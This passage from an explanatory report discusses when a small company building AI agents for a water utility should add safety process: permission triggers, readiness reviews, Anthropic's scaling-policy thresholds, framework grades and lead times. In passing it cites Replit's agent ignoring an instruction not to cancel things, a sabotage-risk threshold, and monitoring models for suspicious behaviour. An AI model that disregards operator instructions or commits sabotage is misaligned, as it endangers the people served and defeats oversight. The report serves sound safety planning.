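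A revision can also weaken a practice, as when Uber went from two operators to one after introducing a tablet that simplified the monitoring task. A company should therefore record why each safeguard exists, so that anyone who later wants to remove it has to address that reason.

### Where the two sides disagree

People who argue about "process" often have different things in mind. One engineer may be defending a ten-minute check by a colleague while another attacks a form with three signatures. Most of the company's safety practices have a light version and a formal one:

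| Practice | Light version | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | An engineer answers five questions | A named person must sign the dated answers before release |
| Failure tests | The team runs the tests it considers useful | A written plan fixes the tests, the pass rules and who checks them |
| Incident log | A shared file that one engineer reads each week | Required fields, deadlines and a recorded review |
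| Access | The agent gets a read-only account | A named person must approve each new permission in writing |

Few arguments for waiting apply to the light versions of the four practices. Boehm and Basili recommend a less formal style for small, noncritical systems, in which the team works through a series of prototypes but still tries to get things right early. An engineer who opposes formal sign-off can still start all four practices in the first week.

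People disagree about whether a team will notice when its product becomes dangerous. Supporters of early formality doubt it, because the planner can stop opening tickets without alerting anyone, and engineers who see a system every day get used to its growing powers. They want compulsory approval so that somebody has to look. Those who would wait think that a small team knows its own product, and that people soon approve routine requests without reading them. Both fears are reasonable, and the night shift's switch to automatic approval at stage C is an example of approval without reading.

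The two sides also disagree about how long a company should delay to prevent an unlikely disaster. The delay affects founders immediately, and a start-up that runs out of money will never deliver a safe product. But if the pumps fail, most of the harm falls on residents who had no part in the decision. The founders can reasonably decide how much of their own money to risk, but they should not decide alone how much risk the residents bear.

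Better evidence might narrow these disagreements. None of these studies compared similar start-ups that introduced formal safety process at different times.

### The summariser and a prototype with live credentials

At stage A, formal release approval would take more time than it is worth. If the company releases twice a week and each approval takes two people an hour each, approvals will take about 200 hours a year, or five working weeks. Approval would not have prevented the near miss of 14 October, but a morning with the shift supervisor might have.

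Suppose that in the second month an engineer wants to test whether the agent can open work orders. The utility lends the company a planner's login, which allows the user to open, change and cancel orders in the utility's live maintenance software. The engineer regards this as a quick experiment. The code is 50 lines long, no customer uses it, and the company will probably throw it away.

The login makes the experiment more dangerous than the finished product at stage B. The worst plausible result of either is a crew at the wrong station while a district loses pressure (S2, E3). But nobody at the utility expects orders from an experiment, so people are less likely to catch a mistake, and controllability worsens from C2 to C3. This raises the sum from 7 to 8 and the level from ASIL A to ASIL B. If the login could also change pump settings, the sum would be 10 and the level ASIL D, the same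 as for a finished pump agent that acts alone.

The arguments for and against early process apply very differently to the two systems:

| Argument | Summariser that can only read tickets | Prototype with a planner's live login |
|---|---|---|
| Late fixes cost more | Weak, because repairs take hours | Beside the point, because a cancelled repair does harm before anyone fixes the code |
| Early design choices fix later hazards | Applies to the route for tool calls | Applies, because a prototype that works may become the product |
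| Habits persist | Plausible but uncertain | Plausible, since borrowed logins could become normal |
| Development can harm outsiders | Weak while the planner opens the tickets | Strong, because an order sends out a real crew |
| The design will change | Strong | Irrelevant, because the login has the same powers under any design |
| A small team can talk | Mostly true | Not enough, because the planner and the crew are elsewhere |
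| Process takes time from learning | Strong | Weak, because a copy of the software can teach the team almost as much |
| Paperwork gives false confidence | True of a signature | True of a signature, but not of an account that cannot cancel orders |

The company should therefore have one formal rule from its first day: nobody gives an agent new access without written approval from a named colleague. The rule takes minutes to follow and will seldom apply at stage A. It also covers the experiment, which a release checklist would miss because the engineer isn't releasing anything.

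The colleague should first ask whether a copy of the maintenance software would do. A copy would be enough if the engineer only wants to see whether the agent can fill in an order correctly. If the experiment needs the live system, the utility can create an account that can only write draft orders and that expires the same evening. Telling the agent not to cancel anything would not be enough, since Replit's agent ignored a similar instruction.

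Somebody at the utility should also approve the test in writing and warn the planner to expect the drafts. During the test, a second engineer should watch each draft appear and have the authority to close the account immediately. This is a lot of process for one afternoon and 50 lines of code, but the engineers can go back to their five questions and shared file once the account has expired.

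## Rules for adding and removing process

The water company's one formal rule is that nobody gives an agent new access without written approval. It applies whenever an engineer wants to connect the agent to something new, no matter how much time has passed. Such a condition is a trigger. The team sets it in advance and must change the level of process when it is met. Engineers who disagree about when to formalise their work can often agree on which conditions would lead them to do it.

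A date is a worse guide than a trigger for when to add process. If the company plans to introduce signed release approvals in January, it may spend the spring signing off a summariser that nobody relies on, or may already have connected an agent to a pump in November. Triggers also let the five people decide while little is at stake. Once a utility has offered to pay for pump control, the founders will find it easier to convince themselves that the existing checks are enough.

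### What to use as a trigger

| Trigger | What it detects | What it misses | How people can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions: an agent gets a new tool or account | New powers, however small the code change | Growing reliance on an agent whose access stays the same | Borrow a colleague's login, or grant broad access at the start |
| Reversibility: an agent can do something that people can't undo in time | Single actions that do lasting harm | Many small mistakes, or a reversible one that nobody notices | Call an action reversible because the software has an undo button |
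| Dependents: more people or services rely on the output | Rising criticality without a release | One very vulnerable user, such as a hospital | Count customers instead of the people they serve |
| Model capability: the model reaches a set score | New abilities that arrive with a supplier's update | A weak model with powerful access | Test the model without its tools, or with poor instructions |
| Team size: the team passes a set number of people | The point where colleagues stop hearing about each other's work | A small team with a dangerous product | Hire contractors, or split the team in two |
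| Incident history: the log reaches a set number or severity | Faults that nobody predicted | Severe failures that haven't happened yet | Report less, or rate events as minor |

Permissions are the best first trigger for a small company because software can compare each agent's access with an agreed list, which leaves little room for dispute. But the planner can start relying on the summaries without any change in permissions. The company can detect this from the event log, which records whether the planner opened a ticket before cancelling a repair. If the planner opened the ticket first for fewer than 90% of the repairs it cancelled in a month, the summariser has become more critical.

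Capability tests can mislead even when nobody is trying to cheat. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step. A team that tests without these techniques may conclude that the model is further from a threshold than it is.

Team size is the weakest of the six for AI agents, since five people can control a town's pumps. Legal size thresholds can miss similar cases. Incident counts are useful but noisy. If the company averages one near miss a month and nothing changes, a trigger set at three in a month will fire by chance about once a year. The company should investigate each time the trigger fires, but it should never relax a practice because the count has fallen, since that would reward people for not reporting.

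Any one trigger should be enough to add process. If the company added up points instead, a small team and a clean incident log could offset a new connection to a pump.

### Reviews between stages of development

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts a scale that NASA uses for spacecraft. A technology starts at level 0 and moves up only after a review, and the reviewers change as it approaches real users.

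| Level | Work | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An idea and the theory behind it | The head of the research team |
| 1 | Quick experiments on sample data | Fellow researchers |
| 2 | Tests in a simulated environment | Whether the results support the research claims |
| 3 | A sturdier prototype | Engineers join the panel |
| 4 | A demonstration with real data | Usefulness, privacy, security and ethics |
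| 5 | Handover from research to product development | Whether everyone involved agrees on the requirements |
| 6 | Code fit for users | Code quality and legal compliance |
| 7 | Connection to existing systems | Data and test suites, with a large role for quality engineers |
| 8 | Final tests, including shadow mode | Representatives of everyone with a stake; launch or not |
| 9 | Live operation and monitoring | Owners and others repeat the review at regular intervals |

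At level 1 of their scale, Lavin and colleagues accept "hacky" code and discourage full test coverage so that researchers can experiment quickly, as long as the code stays organised and maintainable. They want the level 5 review to be difficult because passing it commits people and money to a product. They also concede that the whole scheme may be overkill for a simple use, and that part of it can be enough.

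Two of the rules would help the water company at stage B. First, a system's level is that of its least mature part, so a well-tested alarm agent can't compensate for an experimental work-order agent. Second, any change to a component of a live system sends it back to level 7 or earlier. If the supplier replaced the language model, the company would have to repeat its integration tests even if its own code hadn't changed.

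The evidence for the scale comes from projects that used it, with no comparison group. In one project, a panel of researchers, engineers, scientists and product managers helped a NASA-backed team deal with unbalanced data as it tried to find meteors in camera footage. Lavin and colleagues think the team would probably have missed the remedies without the panel. That is plausible, but they favor the method, so they are not the best judges of what would have happened without it.

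A bigger problem for the water company is that the levels measure how finished a technology is, not how much harm it can do. The 50-line experiment with a planner's live login could send out a real crew, but it would sit near the bottom of the scale, where researchers review each other's work. The company could use the levels to choose its next tests, but it would still need the permission trigger to stop the experiment.

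### Capability thresholds at the largest AI companies

Developers of the most advanced models use triggers based on what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the most heavily revised example. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

- AI can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons.
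- AI can replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
- People rely heavily on AI systems that have enough access and skill to commit sabotage, which could make a later catastrophe more likely.
- AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research in important fields, beginning with AI research itself.

For each threshold, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the research threshold, for example, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone.

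The research threshold shows how hard it is to define a capability trigger. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could double the pace of progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of training used to grow ninefold a year, it would now have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, and wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

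#### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing development. The February 2026 rewrite made that commitment conditional. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that they all have strong safeguards and its own fall short. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

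That argument has force, but it doesn't cover the most likely case, a close race in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic says it may pause then too, but no trigger requires it to. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the change as giving up on hard commitments, though he preferred that Anthropic do so openly rather than silently. Readers also disagreed about what the company had promised. One commenter in the online discussion *responsible scaling policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as depending on other companies.

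Other changes both added and relaxed requirements. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic committed to disclosing when it had removed material from a public report. The same update guaranteed access to the complete report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

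#### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which predates the rewrite.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
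| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The last row matters most, because a company could score three times the median by copying commitments its competitors have already made. But the grades measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. SaferAI, which did the evaluation, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

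The twelve companies' worst scores on triggers were for measures that would let anyone know that one had fired. Seven scored 10% or less for committing to test their models at regular intervals. All twelve scored below 25% for defining their risk tolerance in terms an outsider could check. None scored above 50% for promising to halt development if safeguards proved inadequate.

Two companies weakened their frameworks during the evaluation without a clear justification. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as AI research moving at about twice its 2020–2024 pace, then replaced the figure with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments and dropped outside testing of its safeguards. Its final version also left out the specific capability thresholds that were in its draft. By then, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on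 hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

A vague threshold lets the people who want to continue decide whether they have reached it. The water company can avoid this by using conditions that it or a short program can check.

### Leaving enough time to prepare

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a share-offering document on 10 November 2026 that it had met its research threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

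A forecast can be a better trigger than a measurement because measurements come late. By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research that caused it is over. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the document that it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. In August, it had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the company's figures and thought that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

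The drawback is that outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic withheld forecasts for future models from the public, and that the document didn't specify the models or the expected acceleration.

At least one of the safeguards planned for this threshold was ready in time. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October, five weeks before the company declared the threshold met. The work took seven and a half months, so if Anthropic had waited for the threshold before starting, it would not have had the method until the middle of 2027.

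A company can work backwards from the time a practice takes to build. Suppose the water company will need an engineer on call day and night once *N* = 40 utilities use its product. Hiring and training take *L* = 6 months, and the number of customers doubles every *d* = 3 months. The company has to start when it has:

$$\frac{N}{2^{L/d}} = \frac{40}{2^{6/3}} = 10 \text{ customers}$$

A company that counts its customers only once a quarter may notice the tenth up to three months late. Allowing for that delay lowers the trigger to five customers.

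Pump control needs even more lead time. An engineer can connect the agent to a pump in a few days, but the hazard analysis, the limiter's separate sensor, the trial in shadow mode and the night drill might take six months. The company needs an early trigger that starts this work, such as the first serious conversation with a utility about pumps, and a later trigger that blocks the connection until the work is complete. Developers of frontier models have a harder problem, because a new ability can emerge in training without anyone choosing to add it.

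#### Habits take longest to build

Some people in AI safety argue that a company that intends to stop development at a dangerous point must prepare its staff years ahead. A pause leaves teams idle and worried about their jobs, and researchers who disagree can take their knowledge to a competitor. Nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers operate complex, dangerous technology with very few accidents, but a safety culture like theirs develops slowly. Genesis Health System, an Iowa hospital group, reported that serious safety events fell over about eight years of effort, though its report doesn't define the measure clearly. Even half that time would be too long for an AI company that expects dangerous models in two years.

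One good objection to the comparison with nuclear operators is that they run a familiar technology, whereas AI companies keep building new ones. Makers of computer chips and self-driving cars may be better models. Some of them have a testing team larger than the design team, reward it for finding serious faults, and allow wider use only as evidence accumulates. Another objection is that a company can have only one top priority, and a start-up that puts reliability first may never release anything. Others doubt that any company develops a culture of reliability unless a regulator forces it to.

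The objection about priorities is convincing for a ticket summariser but not for a hospital's water supply. The chip makers' approach suits the move from the first to the second, because the company can widen the agent's use one station at a time and practise stopping while mistakes do little harm. Any of the five engineers is already allowed to stop a release. If nobody has done so in a year, the company should doubt that anybody would at stage C.

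### When to remove a step

If a company only adds process, it ends up with safety clutter. Each new step should have a review date, a sentence explaining which failure it prevents, and a list of the problems it has caught. Suppose a second engineer spends 100 hours a year reviewing the summariser's releases and finds only two spelling mistakes. The company can probably drop that review, because the worst plausible result at stage A is a delayed repair and the automated tests check for the same problems.

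An empty list is much weaker evidence when failures are rare and severe. If the limiter would stop a disaster once every two years on average, the chance of a year in which it stops nothing is:

$$e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$$

So three years in five would be quiet even though the limiter was essential. With 95% confidence, one quiet year rules out only rates above about three disasters a year. A step can also prevent errors that never appear on its list. For example, engineers may ask for narrow permissions because they know a program will reject broad ones.

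The company can learn more about a process step by planting faults than by waiting for real ones. Suppose it gives a review step 20 releases with known errors. If the step catches none of them, it doesn't work, and the company should replace it if the danger it was meant to prevent remains. If it catches 18, the company should keep it unless another step catches the same 18 and relies on different people and equipment. At stage A, the company could also suspend a step for a month and see which errors get through. At stage C, it should suspend steps only in the simulator.

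Anthropic had promised to evaluate its models every three months. In 2024, after finishing one round three days late, it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed, lower-quality tests. The reason is sensible, but a company that relaxes a deadline after missing it will look as if it is excusing itself. Anthropic at least published the lapse, the change and the explanation, so readers could judge for themselves. It similarly archives completed goals with their original wording and dates.

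The water company should let anyone add a step or stop a release, but removing a step should require approval from somebody who doesn't benefit from the time saved. Changing a trigger should require the same approval, especially when the system is close to reaching it. Anthropic revised its research threshold twice in 2026, within months of declaring the threshold met. The revisions may well have improved the definition, but an outsider can't easily tell whether they did or were just convenient for the company.

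### An illustration for the water company

A company can use a ready-made list to decide what to add, but often not when to add it. NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) sorts security practices into four tiers, from an inventory of accounts and equipment to simulated attacks. Each tier builds on the one before, but the guide sets no condition for moving up. The table below pairs some of its practices with triggers. The limits and time estimates are invented for illustration, and another company would need different ones.

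| | From A to B | From B to C |
|---|---|---|
| Start preparing when | The company begins designing an agent that can change the utility's records | The company first discusses pump control with a utility |
| Triggers (any one is enough) | An agent gets an account that can create or change records. One agent acts on another's output. The planner opens fewer than 90% of tickets before cancelling repairs. | An agent gets any route to a pump. Operators set pumps from an agent's reports alone. A near miss could have cut off a hospital. |
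| Checklist due | A short list for each agent and a named owner for the connections | Signed answers linked to dated tests, and a veto for the utility's engineer |
| Failure tests due | STPA of work orders, and 2,995 simulated orders without sending a crew to the wrong station | Full STPA, a tested limiter with its own sensor, a trial in shadow mode and a night drill within four hours |
| Logs due | Messages between agents, their notes, and two severity ratings for each incident | Records that the agents can't alter, and immediate alerts for blocked commands |
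| Access controls due | An inventory of accounts, with an expiry date for each login | The limiter as the only route to the pumps, after a simulated attack on it |
| Time to prepare | Two months | Six to nine months |
| Who may approve an exception | An engineer outside the project and the planner's manager, in writing, for up to two weeks | The utility's engineer, in writing, for one day at a station that supplies no hospital. Nobody may waive the limiter, the ten-line script or the off switch. |
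| Next review of the steps | After six months | After three months, and after any event that could have endangered the hospital |

If a trigger fires before the practices are ready, the company has to reverse whatever set it off. If the cause was a new account, the company can close it. If the cause was that the planner stopped opening tickets, the company can omit repairs that look finished from the summary and link to their tickets instead, so that the planner has to read the tickets before cancelling a visit.

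The company will still need triggers after the move to stage C. In February, the night shift's switch to automatic approval raised the agent's level without any new code or permission. The company should make that switch a trigger too, and have the limiter block the agent's commands whenever the setting changes without the utility engineer's signature.
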